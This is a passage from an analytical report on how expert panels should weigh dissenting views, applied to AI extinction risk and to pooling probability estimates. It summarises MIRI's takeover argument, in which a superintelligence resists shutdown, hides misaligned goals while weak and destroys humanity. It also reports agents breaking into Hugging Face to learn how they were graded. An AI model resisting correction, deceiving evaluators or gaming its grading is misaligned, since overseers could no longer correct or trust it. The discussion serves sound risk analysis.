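Field also randomly assigned respondents to read one of four passages, including one by Russell on alignment and an ordinary news article about AI that did not mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the change was not statistically significant. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, one might expect a bigger shift. But the reading took under five minutes and only 87 people reached the final part, or about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

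People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. About half the respondents (51%) agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI, although most of them didn't know the phrase "instrumental convergence". The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could make a similar complaint about them. A fairer check is to ask each side to summarise the other's argument in a paragraph and let the other side judge whether the summary is accurate.

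### Wegener, Marshall and Duesberg on the checklist

The table applies the seven questions to the three dissenters discussed earlier, using what people knew at the time. Wegener's entry is dated to when American geologists published their symposium on drift, and Marshall's to the year of the *Lancet* paper. Duesberg has two entries because the evidence against him grew so much between his first article and Mbeki's panel.

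| | Wegener, 1928 | Marshall, 1984 | Duesberg, 1987 | Duesberg, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant expertise | Partial: a meteorologist | Partial: a trainee, working with a pathologist | Strong on retroviruses, none on AIDS patients | Unchanged |
| Stated mechanism | Poor: the forces were far too weak | Partial: inflammation, with no proven route to ulcers | Partial: reasons why HIV should be harmless | Poor: drug use could not explain transfusion cases |
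| Claims open to evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, and the evidence had gone against them |
| Engagement with objections | Partial: joined the debate, but critics said he ignored contrary facts | Good: admitted that cause was unproven | Too early to judge | Poor: his arguments had barely changed |
| Independent support | Yes: du Toit's fieldwork | Little: mainly one team's patients | Little | Supporters, but little new research |
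| Conflicts of interest | None apparent | None apparent | None apparent | None apparent |
| Majority's rejection | Mixed: right about the forces, weak on the fossils | Fair: no trial had tested the claim | Incomplete: the disease was poorly understood | Strong: several separate lines of evidence |

Expertise is a misleading criterion here, because Duesberg, who was wrong, had by far the best credentials. Requiring a working mechanism would have excluded Wegener, who was right. All three made falsifiable claims and none had an obvious financial motive, so those two criteria don't distinguish between them. Independent support favours Wegener over Duesberg but doesn't help Marshall.

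Duesberg in 2000 differs from the other two in the rows for engagement with objections and the quality of the majority's rejection. By then virologists had answered his main points with data, and he had hardly responded. In 1987 these rows would not have separated him from Marshall, whose claim also still needed better evidence. That seems right, since Duesberg's challenge was fair when he first made it. A panel that reports regularly should therefore reapply the checklist for each edition.

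The test is weaker than the table makes it look. The table covers only three dissenters, all famous, and anyone filling it in today knows how each dispute ended. An American geologist in 1928 would probably have cited Berry's complaint and marked Wegener "poor" on engagement, then marked his own side's rejection "strong". Panels can reduce this problem by having someone from the minority help fill in the last row.

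Adding up the marks would also be a mistake, since Duesberg in 1987 would score about as well as Wegener in 1928. The table suggests a simpler rule: leaving a position out only if the majority has answered its main arguments with evidence and its supporters have had no good reply. Under this rule, a report would mention Wegener, Marshall and the Duesberg of 1987, but not the Duesberg of 2000.

The rule would admit most cranks, because nobody bothers to refute them. A panel can exclude many of them by also asking whether anyone with direct knowledge of the subject, apart from the proposer, has examined the case and thinks it deserves an answer. Wegener had such support from du Toit, and Marshall had it from the bacteria specialists who welcomed him in Brussels. Lykoudis, the Greek doctor who treated ulcers with antibiotics, might have had none, in which case the panel would have missed him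 even though his treatment was worth a cheap trial.

### Forecasts that nobody can check yet

The checklist is hard to apply to AI takeover because nobody can yet test forecasts of it. The observers in Goldman's eclipse example could check the prediction by waiting for the day, but waiting does little to settle a dispute about an unlikely disaster.

Suppose one expert puts the chance of catastrophe in the next decade at 10% and another at 0.1%, and an assessor considers them equally likely to be right. The first expert then gives a 90% chance of a decade without catastrophe, and the second gives 99.9%. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.999, or about 0.90, so if the decade passes without a catastrophe, the assessor's confidence in the first expert falls only from 50% to about 47%.

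The most useful criteria on the checklist are harder to apply to forecasts. Expertise, mechanism and conflicts of interest are as easy to check for a forecast as for any other claim, but these criteria did not separate the historical dissenters correctly. Engagement and the majority's rejection did, largely because experiments and patient data had come in. Without decisive results, a majority can reject a forecast only with arguments, and a minority can hold on to it without ignoring any data.

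An assessor can still judge those arguments. In Field's survey, for instance, one respondent objected to a reading that extended past trends into the future. They said that extending Moore's law (the steady shrinking of computer parts) the same way would eventually require transistors smaller than the Planck length, which is far smaller than an atom. This is a real objection, and a forecaster can answer it by explaining why the trend should last long enough to matter. A respondent who says only that there is "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization" gives a forecaster much less to answer.

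The near-term predictions suggested earlier can supply some of the missing data, provided the two sides give them clearly different probabilities. Suppose worried experts put the chance that a standard control method will fail on next year's models at 60%, and sceptics put it at 20%. If it fails, the odds shift threefold towards the worried side. If it works, they shift twofold towards the sceptics, because 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. Either result would be far more informative than the ten quiet years, but it would bear directly only on how well people can control next year's models. If the method failed, a sceptic could still argue that people would notice and fix the failure long before anything like a takeover.

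## The criteria applied to current positions on AI risk

A panel writing about AI takeover in October 2026 would have at least five prominent positions to report, play down or leave out. Several of them combine a bold claim with a more cautious one, and the two claims often score differently on the checklist.

### Near-certain extinction

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. Superintelligence means AI that substantially surpasses people in every ability, including scientific and military ones. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. MIRI's essay *The Problem* (2025) makes the same case and puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments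 step in aggressively.

The argument begins with the claim that AI will not stop at human ability. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and developers can add computing power far more easily than evolution can enlarge the brain. In three days, the Go program AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about the game to playing far better than any human. AI that could do AI research would also speed up its own improvement, which Good called an intelligence explosion.

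MIRI then argues that a superintelligence would pursue goals persistently, because finishing a long task in an unpredictable world requires adapting to obstacles and carrying on. Stockfish, the top chess program, drops a plan as soon as the opponent blocks it but keeps trying to win, though it has no feelings about chess. People who tried to switch off a far more general system of that kind, or change its goal, would be obstacles to it too.

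Yudkowsky and Soares think the goals would almost certainly be wrong, because developers do not write them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, which shapes its behaviour without fixing the motives behind it. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) recounts their comparison with evolution. Early humans who enjoyed sweet things found energy-rich food and survived. Their descendants inherited the enjoyment and, once they had enough control over their surroundings, invented sucralose, which is sweet but contains no energy. Similarly, an AI that learned to win people's approval might end up pursuing something that accompanied approval during training but has nothing to do with human welfare. Tests would not reveal this if, as Bostrom warned, the system behaved well only while it was weak. Developers could not learn from the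 mistake afterwards, because it would kill them.

The last step is that a superintelligence indifferent to people would still destroy them. It would have uses for the matter and energy that people live on, and a reason to remove the only species that could build a rival to it. As a minimum for its abilities, MIRI imagines a nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than humans and so do about two hundred years of thinking every week, although their experiments would run more slowly. Yudkowsky and Soares do not predict how it would win, but they say that one can be sure the chess engine Stockfish will beat a human without knowing which moves it will play.

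The mechanism is clearly stated, so critics can say which step they reject. But the conclusion needs every step. Given that someone builds superintelligence, the chance of extinction is

P(persistent goals) × P(wrong goals, given persistent ones) × P(everyone dies, given persistent wrong goals).

The three steps must average about 97% each for their product to reach 90%. At 80% each the product is 51%, and at 60% each it is 22%. Someone who finds every step more likely than not can therefore end up far below MIRI's figure. Kraus (2025) also objects that the case depends on unsettled matters, in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. MIRI replies that the details matter little, because instrumental convergence applies to almost any goal and most possible goals leave no room for people.

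The claim does badly on openness to evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares decline to date superintelligence. On the book's website, in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, they point out that the physicist Leo Szilard could warn the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have said that the first would be ready in six years. This is reasonable, but it means that another year without superintelligence never counts as evidence against them. Yudkowsky was less careful when he was younger. Longterm Wiki, an online compilation and not a primary source, lists an early forecast of a "Singularity by 2021" among his clear misses, along with forecasts about nanotechnology.

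Yudkowsky's best-known success came from a disagreement with Paul Christiano about how fast AI would improve. In 2022 Yudkowsky put at least 16% on an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Christiano put 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Under the rule for updating odds, this result shifts the odds towards Yudkowsky's view of the pace by a factor of about two, but it has no bearing on whether superintelligence would kill anyone.

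One part of the argument does yield predictions about weaker systems. In early 2025 MIRI expected AI to look more stubbornly goal-directed as it got better at long tasks. July's break-in at Hugging Face fits that prediction, because the agents were trying to find out how OpenAI was grading them, but careless test design could also partly explain the break-in.

In the strongest reply, published in 2022, Christiano argued that Yudkowsky conflates the claim that alignment must work on the first critical try with the claim that nobody can learn anything useful from failures before then. Researchers can study deception and rule-breaking in systems too weak to take over, and they have plenty to study from July's break-in. MIRI answers that a system with no real chance of seizing power can't show what it would do if it had one, and neither side can yet prove its point.

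Another reply is that language models learn from human writing and may therefore grasp human values better than earlier designs would have. The physicist Greg Kestin raised this with Soares at the Harvard event described earlier. MIRI answers that a system can pass an ethics test without caring about ethics. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience's median estimate rose from about 50% to about 70% during the event, but none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered them. Ten people are too few to show much, though they were the audience members most likely to have heard the case already.

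The position does fairly well on the remaining questions. Yudkowsky and Soares have worked on alignment for many years but have not built leading AI systems. People who have built them share parts of the argument. Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September, wrote that without more robust alignment he expects people to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence, and that most people could then die, Axios reports. He has argued with Yudkowsky for years, so his support is fairly independent, but saying that most people could die is a much weaker claim than putting the probability at 90%. MIRI is funded by donations, which is a milder conflict of interest than an AI company's.

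The rejections vary in quality. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* accuses the book of building its conclusion into its definition of intelligence. This criticism is partly fair for the last step of the argument, since a system defined as better than people at everything would beat them in a war. But most of the argument is about what the system would want, which the definition does not settle.

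### Language models as a dead end, and a negligible risk

Yann LeCun holds that language models cannot lead to machines that surpass people, and that whatever does will pose negligible risk. He is as qualified as anyone to judge the first claim, but he also has a stake in it, because after leaving Meta he founded a company to build the alternative designs he favours.

The first claim has a poor record where LeCun made it specific. On the Lex Fridman podcast in January 2022, he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn it. By early 2023, OpenAI's chatbots were answering such questions correctly. He can fairly reply that today's leading systems also learn from images and from practice at solving problems, so their success does not show what text alone can do. But then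 "language model" no longer describes the systems a panel is assessing, and the panel should ask him to name a task that those systems will still fail in two years.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, makes dated forecasts. In *six or seven predictions for AI 2026* he counted sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct, and predicted that artificial general intelligence would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. He did the scoring himself, and several of the predictions concerned what systems could not yet do. His judgement that agents had not proved reliable may have been right for 2025. But by May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan, who are sceptics themselves, had written with three colleagues of "mounting evidence" that agents can work for very long periods on certain tasks with little or no human help. Telling the Future's *Is This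 the Singularity?* reports that in September OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. A panel should not treat Marcus's 2025 score as evidence about 2026.

LeCun has also given reasons for thinking the risk manageable, some of which Koçak and colleagues reconstruct from his later appearance on the same podcast. In their reconstruction, he argues that people will have AI assistants at least as clever as any AI that tries to manipulate them, and that these assistants will block the attempts as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also argues that breakthroughs will spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead, and that every past technology has produced countermeasures.

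Koçak and colleagues compared LeCun's position with Roman Yampolskiy's argument that nobody can guarantee control of superintelligence. The two men agree about the present state of the technology and that extinction would be bad, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Yampolskiy makes the strongest reply to LeCun, which is that victims of a cyberattack can repair the damage and try again, but people would get no second chance after an extinction. LeCun's history of countermeasures contains only cases in which people survived to develop them, so it can't show that every failure is recoverable.

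Other sceptics reach LeCun's conclusion for reasons that contradict his or each other's. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, writes that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether it is possible, and that scaling language models won't be nearly enough. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, has suggested that something like artificial general intelligence may already exist. In Mounk's interview, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, he calls extinction a "made-up risk" that comes mainly from science fiction, and puts it on a level with an alien landing. Newport and Kaplan probably formed their views separately, as the question about independent support requires. But they can't both be right about how far AI has come, so a panel can't simply add their reasons together.

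Newport also dismisses the idea that AI could improve itself as a "warmed-over" notion from the 1960s, but an idea's age is not evidence against it. Anthropic's statement that its models wrote 80% of its new code in May is more relevant, although writing code under human direction is still far from designing a better successor alone.

### AI as a technology people can control

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, describe their thesis as an account of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and advice on how to treat AI. Evidence can test the first two. The advice also depends on what people value, so a panel should present it separately.

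Their main prediction is that AI's economic effects will take decades. In May 2026 they endorsed the journalist Derek Thompson's summary of the evidence so far, which was that American growth had been average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and pay were rising even in some jobs that had looked vulnerable. Radiology also fits the prediction. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but the Mayo Clinic has since adopted more than 250 AI models and employs 55% more radiologists than it did then. Prospect reports that Hinton has withdrawn the forecast.

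These figures support the view that adoption has been slow so far, but they are weaker evidence in the dispute over AI takeover than they seem. *AI 2027* forecast the sharp break for after 2026, so its forecast is compatible with much the same national statistics. The evidence from radiology is more informative because Hinton had clearly predicted the opposite.

The essay also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a response to the essay, claims that evidence is already falsifying both predictions. On forecasting, it cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that language models had passed the median member of the public but remained about 20% behind the best human forecasters.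 The institute's extrapolation has the models catching up in mid-2027, so the prediction still holds but may soon fail. On persuasion, the response cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, won most one-on-one debates against humans. The opponents had no special training, so the result is evidence against the prediction but does not refute it.

The safety predictions have fared worse. The original essay argued that poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be good business, so companies would have a reason to keep control. July's break-in weakened that assumption, because OpenAI had not contained its agents. But the break-in happened during a test rather than in a commercial product, so it does not strictly refute the prediction.

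Narayanan and Kapoor respond to this evidence in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026). They write that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but that controlling AI agents is not a solved problem. They are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace if companies and governments invest in it, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also explain how their views on safety have changed, which is the clearest case among the five of people revising a position in print.

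In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) adds that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example from AI that improves itself. This exception makes the view easier to defend and harder to test, since a worried expert could accept the view in full and still expect the discontinuity in 2028.

The strongest published reply is AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes six of the essay's theses, including that adoption will be slow and that control without alignment is enough. *AI is not normal technology* compares human supervision of AI to human-computer teams in chess. Garry Kasparov argued for years that a human working with a computer would beat the best computer alone, but by about 2013 the human had become useless. If the same happens with supervision, human control may be temporary.

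The two camps also disagree about whether hardware controls would work, a factual question that a panel could investigate. MIRI wants governments to track the relevant hardware so that they can halt development. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, the physical bottleneck that made nuclear controls workable, and that rival states can match leading systems within months.

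### Talk of extinction as a distraction

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna object that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI companies are already doing. The harms they list are real, and all three know the subject well. Their objection also contains claims about attention and about what AI systems are, and a judgement about what should come first.

The claim about attention is testable, although nobody seems to have said when the effect should appear. The strongest reply to it is that headlines about extinction did not make people worry less about immediate harms in the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi described earlier. September 2026 offers a larger test. Axios reports that Americans were already growing more negative about AI because of jobs, power bills and data centres long before the extinction debate reached them. If the claim is right, polls should now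 show those complaints fading. Neither test measures the effect on policymaking.

Bender and Hanna describe language models as producing plausible text without understanding. If this is a forecast that the models' abilities will be modest, it has failed, as the Olympiad results and the Hugging Face break-in show. It may be true as a philosophical claim about minds, but MIRI's argument, like Russell's, doesn't depend on machines having minds.

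The judgement about priorities can still hold even if both other claims are wrong. *AI is not normal technology* argues that a risk's importance is its probability times its impact. But a government deciding where to spend its next million also needs to know how much the spending would reduce the risk. Suppose extinction has a 5% chance and an extra programme would remove one millionth of that risk. With eight billion people alive, the programme would save 0.05 × 8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 400 lives on average. A programme against present harms that reliably saves 500 would do better. If the first programme removed one hundred-thousandth of the risk, it would save 4,000 lives on average, far more than the second. The figures are invented, but they show that someone can accept a 5% risk of extinction and still put present harms first. People may also disagree about how to count future generations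 or injustice, and measurement won't settle those disagreements.

### A risk that companies invented

The strong form of this position holds that AI companies made up the risk of extinction to sell products or win favourable regulation. This is false, because Turing and Good wrote about machines taking control decades before any of these companies existed, and Bostrom published *Superintelligence* the year before OpenAI was founded. Even Newport, who thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale, traces the idea of self-improving machines to the 1960s. No defender of the strong form appears to have a good answer to this, so the rule allows it to be left out.

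The weak form holds that companies publicise the risk when it suits them. Hubinger's critics took this view of his September post, published weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, according to Axios. But similar warnings were already public, and he said that the company has no plan for controlling its most ambitious product, which would be an odd way to market it.

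The record on regulation is mixed. OpenAI's chief executive asked the US Senate for a licensing system in May 2023, and the company opposed a California safety bill in August 2024. A defender of the weak form can say that OpenAI wanted only rules that suited it. That may be true, but an explanation that fits both support and opposition is hard to test. Internal documents showing that executives privately gave much lower estimates of the risk than they gave in public would be real evidence for the weak form. MIRI suspects the companies of nearly the opposite, and says their safety work has often seemed "to serve as a fig leaf to ward off regulation".

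If the weak form is true, companies' warnings are less informative. Suppose a company would issue a warning with 90% probability if the danger were serious and 30% if it were not. The warning then triples the odds of serious danger. If commercial motives raise the second figure to 90%, the warning provides no evidence of danger. This does not affect the strength of arguments from people with no financial stake in these companies.

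### What each position earns

| Position | Place in the assessment |
|---|---|
| Near-certain extinction | A section for the argument, and the top of the range for the estimate |
| Language models are a dead end | A sentence, with the failed prediction |
| The risk is negligible | The bottom of the range, and a paragraph of reasons |
| AI as normal technology | A section |
| Extinction talk distracts | A sentence on attention, and a place in any discussion of priorities |
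| Companies invented the risk | Nothing |
| Companies exploit the risk | A sentence where the report discusses conflicts of interest |

Two careful assessors could disagree about several of these judgments. The argument for near-certain extinction gets a section because its steps are explicit and many less pessimistic experts accept some of them. An assessor who cares most about testable claims might give it only a paragraph, since its central prediction can't be checked in time to be useful. Both should report the 90% estimate together with its assumption that governments do not intervene.

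They might also weigh LeCun's record differently. One would say his mistake about the table shows overconfidence, which should also lower trust in his view of the risk. The other would reply that predicting what a model can learn is a different skill from predicting whether people will keep control. The second has the better argument, provided they excuse Yudkowsky's early dates on the same grounds.

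Narayanan and Kapoor are a harder case because their views have changed. An assessor could now place them in the main text, as part of a broad agreement that controlling AI agents needs more work. That would be accurate, but it could leave LeCun and Kaplan as the only sceptics in the report, making the case for scepticism look weaker than it is. The safer choice is to keep the section and give the date of each view in it.

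The last disagreement is over the claim that AI companies invented the risk. The claim does not merit inclusion on its own. But if many readers believe it, an assessor could reasonably add one sentence saying that the idea is older than the companies, much as a climate report might mention natural fluctuations to say that they do not explain the warming.

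## Combining probability estimates without discarding the outliers

Some of the positions a panel reports come with a probability, and a minister who reads the report will often remember one figure. To produce that figure, the panel has to pool its experts' estimates, combining them into one number by a stated rule. Under some rules, an outlier (an estimate far from most of the others) has no effect on the result, so a panel can give a minority view a whole section of the report and still leave it out of the number.

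### Ten experts and four rules

Suppose nine experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and a tenth puts it at 50%. The median is 1%, and so is the trimmed mean, which is the average after dropping the highest and lowest estimates. The arithmetic mean is (9 × 1% + 50%) / 10 = 5.9%.

To take the geometric mean of odds, the panel turns each probability *p* into odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), multiplies the ten odds together, takes the tenth root and converts the result back into a probability. Nine experts give odds of 1 to 99 and one gives even odds, so the pooled odds are the tenth root of (1/99)⁹ × 1, or about 0.016, which is a probability of about 1.6%.

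Suppose a government can buy a safeguard that is certain to prevent the catastrophe and costs 2% as much as the catastrophe would. Buying it makes sense if the chance of catastrophe is above 2%.

| Rule | Pooled estimate | The safeguard | Pooled estimate if one of the nine says 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | Rejected | 1% |
| Trimmed mean | 1% | Rejected | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | Rejected | 0% |
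| Arithmetic mean | 5.9% | Accepted | 5.8% |

The government's decision depends on the rule it uses to combine the estimates. With the median or the trimmed mean, the combined estimate would be the same whether the tenth expert said 2% or 99%.

The last column shows a problem at the other end of the scale. The geometric rule multiplies the experts' odds, so a single estimate of 0% makes the pooled estimate zero, even if the other nine experts all say 50%. Analysts usually replace the zero with a small number, but the result depends on which one, and the expert has probably not been asked. If nine experts say 10% and one says zero, the pooled estimate is 6.5% when the analyst records the zero as one in a thousand, 3.4% for one in a million and 1.7% for one in a billion.

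### Why experts differ

The right rule for combining estimates depends on why they differ. If one expert has the right model of the problem and the assessor can't tell which, the chance of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean of their estimates. For example, if nine experts estimate 1% and one estimates 50%, there is a 90% chance that the answer is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 50%, which gives an overall probability of 5.9%.

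If all ten experts are reading the same evidence with some random error, the geometric mean of odds makes more sense. When everyone learns something that is twice as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, each expert's odds double and so do the pooled odds. With the arithmetic mean of probabilities, the result depends on whether the experts update before or after pooling. Estimates of 1% and 50% average 25.5%, and doubling the odds of that average gives 41%, but if each expert updates first, the average is only 34%. On ordinary political and economic questions, where forecasters mostly share the same information, pools based on odds have often beaten simple averages.

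The median is the safest choice when some answers are junk, such as typing errors or misread questions. But from the numbers alone, an estimate based on a better theory looks the same as a typing error, and the median treats them alike.

### The AI Impacts figures

The median and the mean differ widely in the best-known data on AI. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Headlines about the survey, which Scientific American describes as variations on one theme, used the median.

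The half of the researchers who answered 5% or less contributed at most 2.5 points to the mean of 16.2%, so at least 85% of it came from the other half. A safeguard costing 10% of the possible loss would be worth its cost if the risk were set at the mean, but not if it were set at the median of 5%. The mean was also higher than the median among the safety leaders surveyed before the February summit, at 34% compared with 25%.

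The geometric mean of odds can't be calculated from the raw answers in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), because they ranged from 0% to 100%. The middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. An answer of 0% makes the pooled estimate 0% and an answer of 100% makes it 100%, so with both, the calculation multiplies zero by infinity, which is undefined.

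The AI Impacts team combined forecasts differently for different questions. To estimate when machines will outperform people at every task, it fitted a curve to each person's forecast and averaged the curves, so that unusual forecasts count. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement calls. For extinction, the team reported both the mean and the median. The press chose the median, which was smaller and gives outliers little weight. Few readers would know that the survey's two famous results, a date of 2047 and a risk of 5%, treat outliers in opposite ways.

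The choice between median and mean also affects how much researchers' estimate of the risk seems to have changed since. In the round answered in December 2024, Portfolio reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the same question. The median had doubled in a year, while the mean had risen by about an eighth. People often answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few people near the middle change their answers. The mean moves more smoothly, but a handful of very high answers can shift it. An assessor who reports only one of these may not notice that the other shows a very different change.

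Chatbots' answers may now act as an unofficial pooled estimate. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models in November 2026 and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of the models between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models' answers varied about a fifth as much as the researchers'. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect an average of what people have written, and warns that AI systems may "convey a consensus on AI risk that does not exist among humans." He used a single English prompt, so other wordings might give a wider spread. Still, a panel member who asks a chatbot how likely an AI catastrophe is will probably get a moderate number that leaves out both minorities.

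### When an outlier has a different model

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg published the basic argument for taking outliers seriously in 2010, in a paper called "Probing the Improbable". When an expert calculates that a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance, they argue, the figure holds only if the calculation is sound. The theory may be wrong, the model may leave something out, or somebody may have slipped in the arithmetic. If X is the disaster and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then

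P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose an expert's argument puts the probability of a disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed and a 1% chance of disaster if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand, to the overall probability. That is a hundred times the expert's figure, so the expert's calculation barely affects the total.

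The designers of the American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954 as Castle Bravo made such an error. They wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in it would not add to the explosion. More precise arithmetic would not have caught this mistake, and the yield was about two and a half times what they had predicted.

The nine experts who estimate a 1% risk may all rely on one argument, for instance that people can always switch a machine off. If so, they count as closer to one opinion than to nine, and the pooled estimate depends on the probability *w* that the tenth expert, who estimates 50%, has the right model. That estimate is 1% × (1 − *w*) + 50% × *w*. The safeguard is worth buying if the result exceeds 2%, which happens when *w* is above 1/49, or about 2%. The assessor should therefore buy it unless they are about 98% sure that the tenth expert is wrong.

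The weak point in the formula is P(X | not A). A mistake in the physicists' argument that a particle collider is safe removes one reason for thinking it safe, but doesn't show that it is dangerous. The assessor then needs another estimate, and for events without precedent there may be no good one. Doubt about arguments moves very high estimates towards the middle as well as very low ones. If there is a 30% chance that the argument for a 90% risk of extinction is flawed, and the risk would otherwise be 5%, the estimate drops to 64.5%.

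Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, reached a stronger conclusion about climate change in 2009. He noted that scientists don't know how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause, or even how wide their uncertainty should be. If they knew the spread of possible outcomes, they could use a bell curve, on which extreme warming quickly becomes improbable enough to ignore. But when the spread itself is uncertain, they have to average over many bell curves, some very wide. The result has a "fat tail", meaning that the chance of an outcome shrinks slowly as the outcome gets worse.

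A fat tail can make an ordinary cost-benefit calculation unusable. Suppose each tenfold larger loss is ten times less likely. A loss of 100 with a 1% chance adds 1 to the expected loss, a loss of 1,000 with a 0.1% chance adds another 1, and so on, so the total has no limit. In Weitzman's version, which he called the dismal theorem, people's welfare also falls without limit as their consumption approaches zero. Society should then be willing to pay almost anything to avoid the tail, and the economist's assumptions about the worst cases determine the result.

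William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel Prize for his work on climate economics, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. He doubted that people have such preferences, since they accept small risks of death every day for modest gains. On Weitzman's assumptions, he pointed out, people would spend without limit to deflect an asteroid with a tiny chance of hitting the Earth. Weitzman accepted that the loss can be capped, but said that the results then depend heavily on where the cap is set.

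Nordhaus seems right about the infinite answer, but a panel on AI doesn't need it. Weitzman's smaller point, that averaging over models that might be right gives more weight to extreme outcomes than the typical model does, holds without it. A panel that takes the median removes that extra weight before anyone has discussed whether the extreme model is any good.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

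If outliers hold different models, perhaps experts should argue until they agree, so that the panel doesn't have to pool their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this between June and October 2022 in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where 169 people estimated the chance of various catastrophes by 2100. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other risks. They forecast alone, then discussed their reasons in teams, then in teams that mixed the two groups, and finally read what other teams had written. The organisers paid for good arguments and for accurate guesses of what the other participants would say, because they could not pay anyone for correctly predicting human extinction.

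After months of paid debate, few participants had changed their estimates much. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Seven participants answered exactly zero, and the middle 90% of the remaining estimates ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

The institute published a smaller follow-up study in 2024. It brought together 22 people, half of them worried and half sceptical, and asked them to work out what would change each other's minds. By the end, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The most useful question they found was whether an independent evaluator would conclude by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even learning the answer to that would be expected to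 narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. Much of their dispute was about timing, since the two groups were much closer on the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would have severely bad effects on humanity in that time, and the worried group gave 40%.

The arithmetic mean of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.7%. The safeguard with a 2% risk threshold would be adopted using the first figure and rejected using the second, and neither figure represents either side's view. When estimates differ this much, an assessor should report both with the reasons for each, and add a pooled figure only if a decision requires one.

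Some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts have since resolved. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts 8.6%. Both estimates were far too low, and a forecaster who gave 40% in 2022 would have looked like an outlier. Across all the near-term questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. Forecasters' accuracy on these questions also didn't correlate with their estimates of extinction risk, so the results give no reason to prefer either group's figure for 2100.

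Experts also disagree in this way about questions other than extinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%. A median in the fifties would suggest that experts think success is about as likely as failure, when about half of them were fairly confident one way or the other.

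### The fifth expert at Livermore

Combining estimates can also fail in the opposite way, by letting one person control the result. In the 1980s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to estimate how often earthquakes might shake nuclear plants in the eastern United States, where strong earthquakes are rare and records are short. The electricity industry's research institute ran a separate study. Livermore asked one group of experts where and how often earthquakes would happen, and five others how hard the ground would shake at a given distance. The laboratory published results for 69 sites in 1989.

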